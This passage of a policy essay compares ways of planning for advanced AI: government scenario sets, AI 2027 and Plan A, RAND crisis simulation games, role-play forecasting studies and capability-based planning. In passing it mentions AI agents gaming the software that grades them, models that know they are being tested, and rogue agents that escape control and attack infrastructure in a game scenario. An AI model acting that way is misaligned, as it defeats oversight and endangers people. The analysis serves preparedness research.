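| Open Frontier | Finance and professional services lay people off, but well-paid new roles are scarce | Workers who learn to audit AI systems | Partial success, though many still take a pay cut |
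| Augmented Growth | Firms want people to direct teams of agents | Most who finish the course | Success |
| Transformation Economy | Agents complete whole projects, and supervisors overrule them less and less | The colleges more than the students | Failure |
| Take-Off | Supervisors approve recommendations they barely understand | Almost nobody | Failure, with false comfort about human control |

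The courses are the best option in one scenario and a waste of money in two. A right to retrain that is not tied to one occupation would be more robust. In the two worst scenarios, students could use it to train for work that depends on skilled hands or personal contact, where the new jobs are. The department could also let the budget rise automatically with unemployment, and track how often human supervisors overrule their AI agents as a signpost. If that rate keeps falling, the department should stop opening new courses in supervision.

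The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios. The department assessed what each would mean for patients, staff and equal treatment, and checked the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This makes sense if the aim is to find where the health service would fail under the most pressure. But these three scenarios cannot show which plans would waste money if AI proved less reliable than expected, and the selection leaves out Open Frontier, in which attacks on critical infrastructure become frequent without any great advance in AI.

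Backcasting starts with a future that the government wants and works backward. The Government Office for Science offers two versions. Officials can write a new preferred future, or they can describe the best outcome that Britain could achieve within each existing scenario. The second version suits a country that has little influence over how capable AI becomes or who builds it.

Suppose the goal is that by 2030 any public office can stop using one company's AI within a month and carry on working. Offices would have to rehearse the switch in 2029, which would require contracts with a second supplier in 2028 and, in 2027, records in a format that any system can read. Officials would start now by listing where offices already depend on AI. They then separate the steps they control from those they can only influence. They can write contracts and set formats, but in the Transformation Economy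 scenario two companies supply nearly the whole market, so a second supplier may exist only if Britain and its allies have helped keep one in business.

The office also recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that should work but fails, a trend that should continue but stops, and an event that nobody expected. An example of the first is a safety check that AI companies and governments have agreed on but cannot cover everything a very general system might do.

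### How the scenarios have aged

The office wrote the first edition in late 2023, dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. Each scenario included imagined "turning points" in 2025, a year that had already begun when the edition was published.

Some of the turning points did not happen. "AI Disappoints" had an "AI bust" in 2025, with investors fleeing and start-ups collapsing, but according to the 2026 edition, outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200 per cent that year. "AI 'Wild West'" was more accurate. It had authoritarian states start selling cheap, capable AI around the world in 2025, and in January of that year the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. The office did not offer either event as a prediction, but a failed turning point still makes a scenario harder to use, because readers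 have to invent another route to the same ending.

An annex to the 2026 edition lists what the office changed.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is unlikely to disappoint outright; adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, since mass job losses require it |
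| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1; cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

The capability scores for "Wild West" (2023) and Open Frontier (2026) are not directly comparable, because the scale changed between editions. AI that made convincing long videos and cloned voices scored 3 in 2023, but AI that can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks scores only 1 in 2026. A department that compared the scores would see a decline in capability, even though the office had greatly raised its expectations.

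The slowest of the earlier scenarios, "AI Disappoints", was the first to be overtaken by events. It describes a 2030 in which AI still struggles with tasks of several steps and only a few organisations use semi-autonomous agents. By February 2026, four years before that date, leading models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50 per cent on METR's measure.

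The 2023 team treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, and left it out of the five main scenarios. Two and a half years later, the office included Take-Off, in which self-improving AI surpasses experts at almost everything, among its five main scenarios. A ministry that had prepared only for the main scenarios from 2023 would not have prepared for this one.

The list of uncertainties lasted much better, and the office kept all five with small adjustments when it reviewed them in 2026. Several of the questions it attached to the old scenarios are still good, such as how evaluators can trust a safety test if the AI knows it is being tested. A department could safely reuse the questions from an old edition, but would need to check every statement about what AI can do.

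The second edition is also becoming outdated. Six months after it appeared, AI does not fit neatly into any of its three levels of capability. In mathematics, AI has already passed the lowest level, shared by Slow Burn and Open Frontier, at which AI in 2030 supports science but remains limited at producing new insights. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network and credited its main ideas entirely to an AI model, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported.

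AI has done less well in other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. The office describes these weaknesses at its lowest level. A single capability score cannot represent AI that proves famous theorems but writes mediocre research reports. The office already distinguishes fields where a computer can check the answer from fields where people must judge it, and the next edition could score the two separately.

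The middle level, which the office calls a continuation of current trends, is also closer than its date suggests, at least for software. By the office's figures, the length of task that models could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. AI at the middle level completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 170 hours, fewer than four further doublings away. Models would reach that length in early 2027 at the recent pace, or in spring 2028 at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, which the edition also quotes.

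The office correctly warns that the measure covers well-defined software tasks and provides little evidence about the rest of a remote worker's job. Still, a cybersecurity team should not assume the middle level won't arrive until 2030.

### Scenarios that branch

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published its own five scenarios in July 2025. It also started systematically, but then relied more on judgement. CFG drew on its staff and senior fellows, took structured feedback from a separate group of experts, and compared notes with the team behind *AI 2027*. It places its scenarios only approximately, on dimensions it does not define precisely. This lets the scenarios follow a chain of events more freely than a profile of six scores allows, but makes it harder to check what the set leaves out.

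In the first scenario, "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors. Good data runs short, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source work, and by 2027 small, cheap models run on local machines in many languages. The scenario then splits into two branches. In "A Bright Winter", slow and decentralised AI brings trust and wide access by 2029. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the same technology leads to a darker outcome.

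Branching separates the effects of a technology from the effects of what people do with it, much as the British pairs do, but within one story. It also shows when a decision can still change the outcome. A government reading "The Plateau" would look at what happened just before the split and ask which branch its current policies favour.

The premise of "The Plateau" has not held. The mathematical results of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with models that struggle with basic reasoning, and investment surged, though agents that game their graders remain a problem. Scenarios in which AI progress stalls, such as "The Plateau" and the British "AI Disappoints", have so far become outdated fastest. They are still worth rewriting, because progress could still slow from a higher level.

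### One story in detail

*AI 2027* follows a single path, in which AI takes over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called it a "scenario forecast" on a Lawfare podcast. The story proceeds month by month, and statistics beside the text change as the reader scrolls. The team based it on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts, and meant it as their best guess.

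Because this form states what happens and when, readers can check it as time passes, which they can't do with the British scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the story with foreseeing the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026. The blogger helped write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the text with events. A correct early chapter is evidence that the team understands AI products. It is much weaker evidence for the later chapters, which depend on how a superhuman system would behave and how governments would react.

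The AI Futures Project published its second long story, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It is mainly a recommendation. The team does not expect governments to follow the plan, but predicts what would happen if they did. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened.

The plan works in steps, which Astral Codex Ten sets out:

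1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race. Neither trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
3. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The team estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent.
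4. They move the chips to data centres that each side's inspectors can monitor, and make AI research public so that dozens of companies can catch up.
5. In the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the middle of the decade they pause at about the level of the most gifted people.
6. These systems, confined to guarded data centres, spend years working on how to make more powerful AI trustworthy. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

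Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The detail helped the team choose a date, which a general call to slow down does not provide. The team estimated that 1.5 per cent of chips would stay hidden, and that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous system. Arms-control treaties also tend to lapse, and the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. As chips improve, a small laboratory will eventually be able to train what now takes a huge data centre. All three problems limit how long the delay can last. A short scenario with a cooperation score of 5 would not have raised them.

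The team calls this *scenario scrutiny*. Anyone proposing a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and notice where the story becomes hard to write. The test suits plans that depend on a long sequence of events, but it would be excessive for a retraining course.

Plan A also has weak points, most of them political. It deliberately assumes that America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it normally would. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American politicians would have to accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by about 2028. The same reader thought it odd that no government in the scenario takes over the AI companies, which could appeal to voters more than a complicated treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* distinguishes two kinds of criticism that apply to any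 recommended future, that trying to follow it would fail and that trying would destroy other things people value. Scenario scrutiny is better at finding the first kind.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the complaint that Plan A mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. This is a fair point about how people will read the scenario. A sentence such as "the two countries agree" is a wish, and "the economy then doubles every year" is a forecast that depends on the wish, but both appear in the same tense on the same page. Marking each step as a choice or a consequence would solve most of the problem.

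These types of scenario serve different purposes. A set of contrasting scenarios helps a department find policies that hold up in several futures, while a branching scenario helps it identify the decision point. A forecast told as a story makes a theory of AI progress testable against events. A story about a recommended future reveals the missing steps in an ambitious plan. Readers run into problems when they use one type for another's purpose, for instance by testing a policy only against *AI 2027* and calling it robust.

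### The main objections

Officials with fixed budgets often complain that scenarios come without probabilities. The Government Office for Science excludes estimates of likelihood from its 2026 edition, and argues that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this kind of uncertainty. But officials who give five scenarios equal attention are implicitly treating each as if it had a one-in-five chance.

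Officials who disagree about how likely a scenario is can ask how likely it would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If the precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in that scenario alone, it is worth buying when the probability is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a £1 billion backup for the benefits system that would prevent £20 billion of damage in the Take-Off scenario is worth buying if the probability is above 5 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 10 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 40 per cent can then agree on the backup while still disagreeing about the probability. The method does not help if one of them puts the chance at 2 per cent, which is below the threshold, or if nobody can estimate the damage.

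Authors can also publish rough odds. According to a column by the Japanese firm Timewell, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance and Plan D, the most likely of the alternatives it considered, a 25 to 50 per cent chance. These ranges are wide, but even the top of Plan A's range is too low for a government to rely on that plan.

The five scenarios in the 2026 set represent only one in 3,125 of the 15,625 profiles, but many profiles are incoherent and many others differ by a single point, which is too little to matter for policy. The more serious problem is that the set omits a whole type of future, in which AI is very capable but little used. In every scenario where AI reaches at least the middle level of capability, adoption scores 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, habits or costs could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, and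 Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this future. A department could add it as a sixth scenario to test whether its plans depend on people using what AI can do. Testing plans against far more futures than anyone could write up requires another approach, which derives general capabilities from many scenarios.

Both editions also deliberately leave out new action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The first edition acknowledges that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. The omission is reasonable for testing policies, but it is a drawback when other people read the scenarios. In 2023 the office showed them to 32 members of the public in two rounds of workshops. The participants preferred the scenario in which AI disappoints. They also found risks easier to imagine than benefits, which the office attributes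 partly to the scenarios' design.

The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario already includes British diplomacy. A department that used it to test a proposal for international standards would be testing the proposal in a world where it had already partly succeeded.

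Readers may also mistake the detail in a vivid story for evidence. Each added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Writers of long stories can say which steps are essential. *AI 2027* could be wrong about every company and election in it and still be right that AI will speed up AI research, which is the part a government would need to plan for.

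Finally, a published forecast can change what people do, an effect called *reflexivity*. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, later put at about every two years, and the pattern held for some fifty years. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps based on it, setting out for equipment makers what the next generation of chips would need and by when. Companies invested to keep up because they expected everyone else to. The forecast thus helped bring about the progress it predicted, though that progress also had to be physically possible and customers had to buy the chips.

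A warning can reduce the chance of the disaster it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 70 per cent chance if nobody warns of it, and for every ten points in the published forecast, governments take steps that cut the real chance by five points. A forecaster who publishes 70 per cent brings the real chance down to 35 per cent and looks like an alarmist. The only forecast that would still be accurate after publication is about 47 per cent, since 70 − 0.5 × 47 is about 47. Accurate forecasting is still possible in principle despite this reflexivity, but the forecaster has to know how people will react, and nobody knows that for AI.

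Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, among them US Vice President JD Vance. It may have made some readers more cautious and persuaded others that the race was under way and had to be won. Plan A openly aims to influence events. Its authors followed it with a one-page summary and proposals for domestic regulation, and Timewell reports that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

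A fair test of such stories would rely mainly on the predictions that readers could least influence. AI companies were already building coding agents when *AI 2027* came out, so the story probably had little effect on their arrival, and the team deserves credit for predicting the timing. Whether the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 will be much weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because the people who predicted one were also advocating it.

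## Simulation games of AI crises

Whoever writes a scenario decides how everyone in it behaves. In Plan A, for example, the AI Futures Project could assume that the American government made good choices. In a simulation game, players make the choices, and they may not do what the designers expected. Armed forces have long rehearsed wars this way, and researchers now run similar games about crises caused by advanced AI.

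### How a policy game works

The organisers of a policy game give each player a role, such as treasury secretary or head of an AI company, with its own interests and powers. They describe a starting situation, often through invented news or intelligence reports, and the players make their first moves with incomplete information. An umpire decides the results, using fixed rules or judgement, and describes the new situation. The players then move again. Afterwards, everyone discusses which decisions went wrong and what would have helped.

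A workshop on written scenarios is less demanding than a game. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes one held in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, AI researchers and people from industry spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. Three scenarios featured superintelligence, and the suggested response to each of those was international cooperation. That is sensible advice, but nobody in a discussion has to speak for the rival government that would need to agree. A game gives that role to a player, who can refuse the agreement or sign it while planning to cheat.

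Time pressure also brings out disagreements that can go unnoticed in a written plan. A plan may require the government to disconnect the affected data centres. In a game, someone has to name those centres within a few minutes, and the player responsible for the economy may object that the banks run on the same machines.

### RAND's games on the day after AGI

RAND's "Infinite Potential" series puts players in a crisis that advanced AI has just caused. It adapts RAND's older "The Day After" method, which researchers used to study nuclear proliferation before RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied it to attacks on information systems. According to Girven, who works on the series, the team ran 52 games on nine scenarios in about a year, aiming to improve preparedness rather than make predictions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the centre responsible for the series has held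 hundreds of simulations in all.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game for 10 to 16 players that needs no preparation. In many games the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each game is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, who discuss their options and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players judge their first response with hindsight. Some groups also use backcasting to work out what the government could have done beforehand.

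Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts later compare notes from several games to identify the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players lacked, and the "playbooks" (plans that officials write and check in advance) they wanted.

The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Players from government, business and civil society faced severe economic disruption from advanced AI, in a period when economic stability, technical control and the public's acceptance of its institutions might all collapse. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers far too fast for existing safety nets. Sytsma concludes that the disruption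 could outpace every tool the government now has.

That warning compares how fast jobs disappear with how fast governments can respond, and a game measures neither. A labour ministry can check how fast its offices process claims, but the rate of job losses in a game depends on what the scenario assumes about AI. The 26 games are therefore better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how many jobs will disappear.

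Organizations outside government may also be able to respond. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw partly on five RAND exercises to examine how companies and civil society groups could reduce risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time. They reason that private firms do most of the advanced research and that much of AI's impact falls outside the state's direct control. A game with only cabinet members as players would tend to miss such options.

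### What players lacked in a cyberattack

The four Robot Insurgency games, which RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025, produced a detailed list of missing capabilities. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and do not communicate.

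Players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same emergency, so blaming the wrong actor in the first days could rule out the right response later.

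| What players wanted | Why | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A fast way to trace an attack to its source | The possible responses exclude one another | Companies employ most of the AI experts |
| Selective shutdown of robots, vehicles and other connected machines | They doubted that a general shutdown was feasible | Many owners and foreign makers; the attackers may already control the switches |
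| Rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI model | To judge the threat and find countermeasures | Network owners hold the necessary information |
| Secure communications and backups for essential services | The attack could disable the existing systems | The government must build them before the crisis |
| A detailed response plan | They would need one whoever was responsible | Players thought the United States had not done the groundwork |

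Some of these gaps were basic. Players who wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure did not know which infrastructure that was, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two games, players discussed building off-switches into consumer products but worried about security and civil rights.

Players could not agree on who was responsible, so they also looked for actions that would make sense whoever it was. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots.

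In other games in the series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten games with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI leads to a pandemic. A government that wanted to prepare for both a rogue agent and a virus would need to know which capabilities would help with both, since it could justify paying for those first.

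### Intelligence Rising

In "Intelligence Rising", players represent competing states and AI companies. Gruetzemacher (2024) describes twelve recurring patterns from 43 games, based on the experience of the people who ran them. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) published a version of this work in the journal *Futures*.

Players often reached international agreements on AI, but the agreements came under strain. This matters for Plan A, which depends on one such agreement lasting a decade. If the game is a reliable guide, negotiators should put at least as much effort into how each side would detect cheating as into getting the agreement signed.

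Cybersecurity was another recurring theme. A developer's lead lasts only while rivals cannot steal its model, and a developer that fears theft has a reason to use its model before it has finished testing it. Unexpected crises also changed the course of many games. An accident or an attack could force a team to abandon a research plan it had spent several turns on. Gruetzemacher found that races between developers were destabilising, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile.

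The two series differ in how much the players' decisions affect what happens next. In Intelligence Rising, rivals sit in the same room, and one team's decision changes the problem the next team faces. In Robot Insurgency, all the players advise the same president, and RAND has written the second turn in advance, so the AI agents turn out to be responsible whatever the players recommended. A fixed story makes games easier to compare, but it cannot show whether the players' first response would have worked.

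### Three objections

Most players are not the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One game had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official among 12 players, nine of whom were junior analysts. Players also don't face the consequences of their choices, so they can recommend cutting off a region's power without having to answer to anyone who lives there.

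Still, the mixture of players helps in interpreting one result. People in all four games called for better ways to trace AI attacks, so the result did not depend on officials taking part. It would be more suspect if only the analysts had called for this, because some of them study AI attacks professionally.

The second objection is that designers build the findings they expect into the game. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI in the Robot Insurgency scenario. It also wanted to learn which capabilities players wished they had, and gave them a crisis severe enough to overwhelm any government. Players were therefore almost certain to find current capabilities insufficient. The gaps they named, and how often they named the same ones, are more informative.

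The problem is worse in Intelligence Rising because its designers also run the games and later describe the patterns. Suppose two teams rush to release a powerful system and the umpire has to decide whether it causes a disaster. An umpire who believes that racing is dangerous will tend to decide that it does. A conclusion from 43 games that "races are destabilising" would then partly reflect the umpires' own opinion as well as the players' behaviour. How players treat one another, such as whether they keep a promise, is less exposed to this bias because the umpire does not decide it.

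Thirdly, other teams have rarely repeated these games to see whether they get the same results. Even RAND's four Robot Insurgency games differed slightly in their scenarios and options. Four games is also a small sample, so a shared response could be due to chance. If half of all such groups would respond in a certain way, four out of four groups would do so about one time in sixteen. Smith and colleagues accept this limit and defer judgements about the best policies until each scenario has been run many more times.

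Varying one feature of the game at a time would be a better test than running more games with the same designers and assumptions, which would add little. For example, RAND could tell half of its groups in the first turn that AI agents were behind the attack, and not tell the others. If the informed groups avoided threatening China and agreed on a response sooner, that would be evidence that tracing attacks quickly is worth paying for, whereas the current evidence is only that players asked for it. RAND could also have someone who doubts that AI will escape control write a version of the second turn, and give the notes to analysts who do not know which version each group played.

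### How well role-play predicts decisions

Researchers have tested role-play against real events, though not for AI. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, gave people descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. Some were game theorists and some were students using their own judgement. Other students acted out the dispute in the roles of the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

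Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, covers eight conflicts.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than students who guessed what would happen, while role-play was right about twice as often as either. A forecast can be useful without being exactly right, so Green also compared the methods on usefulness and reached the same conclusion.

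Role-play probably does better because each party's decision depends on what the others do, which is hard for one person to work out. For example, someone playing a union leader may refuse an offer from an employer who has just insulted them, even though a person imagining the strike alone might conclude that the union should accept it.

These results weaken the objection that players are not real decision-makers. Green's role-players were students, yet they predicted the real parties' actions more accurately than specialists who analysed the conflict from outside. In the wider research, expertise also made little difference to accuracy. A mostly junior group may therefore predict a committee's decision quite well, but it still needs officials to say whether a particular shutdown is legally and technically possible.

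In Green's earlier study of six conflicts, role-play made 44 per cent fewer errors than game theory. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2012) concludes that biases in the study's design favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger. Armstrong is not a neutral critic, because he has worked with Green on other research. The later study found an average error reduction of 47 per cent, but it is only partly a new test because five of its eight conflicts came from the earlier research.

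The main weakness is the small number of conflicts. If the 105 forecasts were independent, the margin of error on the 62 per cent success rate would be about nine points either way. But groups acting out the same dispute are likely to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. A method that suits labour disputes might also do badly in a nuclear crisis, and eight conflicts are too few to tell. The role-plays ended in the wrong decision 38 per cent of the time, so a minister who has watched one game should not treat its ending as a prediction.

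Green's results also apply better to Intelligence Rising, where opposing sides interact as they did in Green's experiments, than to Robot Insurgency, where players never meet an opponent. But Green's experiments used conflicts that had already happened, and the parties, their aims and the possible decisions were known in advance. The designers of an AI crisis game invent the situation, and one of the parties may be an AI system whose aims nobody understands. A student can imagine being a union leader, but has no comparable basis for playing a rogue agent. Role-play also cannot show how likely the crisis in either series is, or whether a technical measure would stop it.

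Forecasters who compared each conflict with similar past ones also did better than the game theorists, getting 45 per cent of their forecasts right. Their method is cheaper than role-play and would be a sensible first step where good precedents exist, such as negotiations over arms inspections.

Role-play would be most useful on narrow questions about AI, such as whether a government would let foreign inspectors into a data centre after a serious accident. Ten groups could act out the negotiation from the same briefing. If seven refused the inspectors, officials would have a reason to prepare for a refusal, though this wouldn't mean that the probability of one was 70 per cent. Events would settle some of these questions within a year or two, and the organisers could then check which groups were right.

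## Testing government capabilities against many scenarios

The players in RAND's games asked for whatever would have helped in the crisis they faced. No government can pay for everything that players in such games request, so it needs a way to choose. Most governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked ones. In planning under deep uncertainty, planners start with the capabilities and count how many different crises each would help in.

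### What a risk register leaves out

Britain's National Risk Register is a careful example of ranking risks. It is the public version of the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains how officials compile both. Each department describes a "reasonable worst case" for each of its risks. It then estimates the chance of that case happening at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. It also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Officials plot the results on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows that they still identify the most significant risks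 this way.

The matrix's first column covers chances below 0.2 per cent and the last covers those above 25 per cent, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, and each column represents chances about five times greater than the one before. A small error in an estimate therefore usually leaves an event in the same column, but the disagreement about AI is much larger. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 0.1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, the event belongs in the first column by one estimate and in the last by the other.

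Departments would also struggle to produce an estimate at all. They assess accidents using data and models, and attacks by weighing the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Neither method would suit AI agents that escaped their developer's control, because there are few past cases to model and no accepted way to judge an agent's intent.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues object that the assessment leaves out emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Their description of the horizon is a little harsh, since the official method allows five years for unintentional risks.

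The floor probably excludes less than the other filter, although it sounds stricter. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.002 per cent over two years, a hundredth of the upper limit of the lowest column. Most people who worry about losing control of AI would put the chance far above the floor. But officials need a number to compare with the floor, and they may leave out a risk if they can't defend any number for it.

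The horizon matters more, because some capabilities take nearly as long to build as the period the assessment covers. Suppose that AI agents have a 0.1 per cent chance of accidentally shutting down a regional power grid in the next five years, and a 20 per cent chance in the five years after that. The risk starts in the lowest column. Four years from now, the five-year window will cover most of the dangerous period, and the risk will move to the fourth column. If the government then starts setting up a response team that takes four years to build, the team will be ready three years after the danger began. The government now updates its assessments several times a year, as Professional Security's *what experts say about risks* reports, but frequent updates do not lengthen the window.

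A member of the House of Lords committee that examined the system similarly complained that it rarely looked more than two years ahead and was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

The register also separates acute risks, which may need an emergency response, from chronic ones, which governments usually address by changing policy. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the next register, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. That classification suits slow harms, such as the spread of misinformation, much better than a rogue agent that has to be stopped within hours.

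The Cabinet Office intended the National Risk Register to cover a representative set of risks, not every risk, so that planners could prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition includes a destructive cyberattack on a water company, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. Emergency water supplies would be just as useful if an AI agent did the damage by mistake. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* separately covers 26 longer-term risks. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Narayan, announced the "first steps" towards a plan for serious incidents caused by AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

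### Choosing without agreed probabilities

In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed an alternative called Robust Decision Making. An analyst takes a plan that a government might adopt, tests it against many possible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The government changes the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analyst tests it again. The work can start without agreement on how likely each future is.

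A common measure in this kind of analysis is *regret*, how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option available there. If *V*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in scenario *s*, and *V**(*s*) is the highest value of any option in that scenario, the regret is *V**(*s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*). A cautious planner can choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

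Suppose a health ministry can buy either a drug that works against one virus or a laboratory that can respond to many. The drug is worth 10 if the expected virus arrives and nothing if a different one does, while the laboratory is worth 7 in both cases. The largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best choice, is 7 for the drug and 3 for the laboratory, so a cautious planner buys the laboratory. A planner who maximises expected value buys the drug only if the expected virus has more than a 70 per cent chance of being the one that arrives. Ranking scenarios by likelihood is therefore a good method when the ministry has good grounds for that much confidence, but a plan built around influenza turned out badly when the next pandemic was a coronavirus.

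Capability-based planning uses a range of scenarios to work out what a government must be able to do. American defence planners use it. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of target capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, but 12 of them were about terrorism, so the list focused heavily on that threat. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and officials had a "red team" challenge its findings for the first time. According to Mengesha and colleagues, such programmes could already assess preparedness for AI, but they lack a suitable set of AI scenarios.

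### Building the matrix

Mengesha and colleagues developed scenarios for four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three axes with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Capability concentrated or widespread | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has or has not repeatedly improved itself |
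| Concentration of power | Outcome intended or not | Use of AI authorised or not | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Outcome intended or not | Use of AI authorised or not | Capability concentrated or widespread |
| AI and cyberattacks | Outcome intended or not | Capability concentrated or widespread | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three two-way axes give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the full design has 32. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, which suggests that a few combinations have no scenario. The British scenarios for 2030 had to be few enough for people to discuss. A larger library is practical here because a rater only has to judge whether a particular power would help in each scenario.

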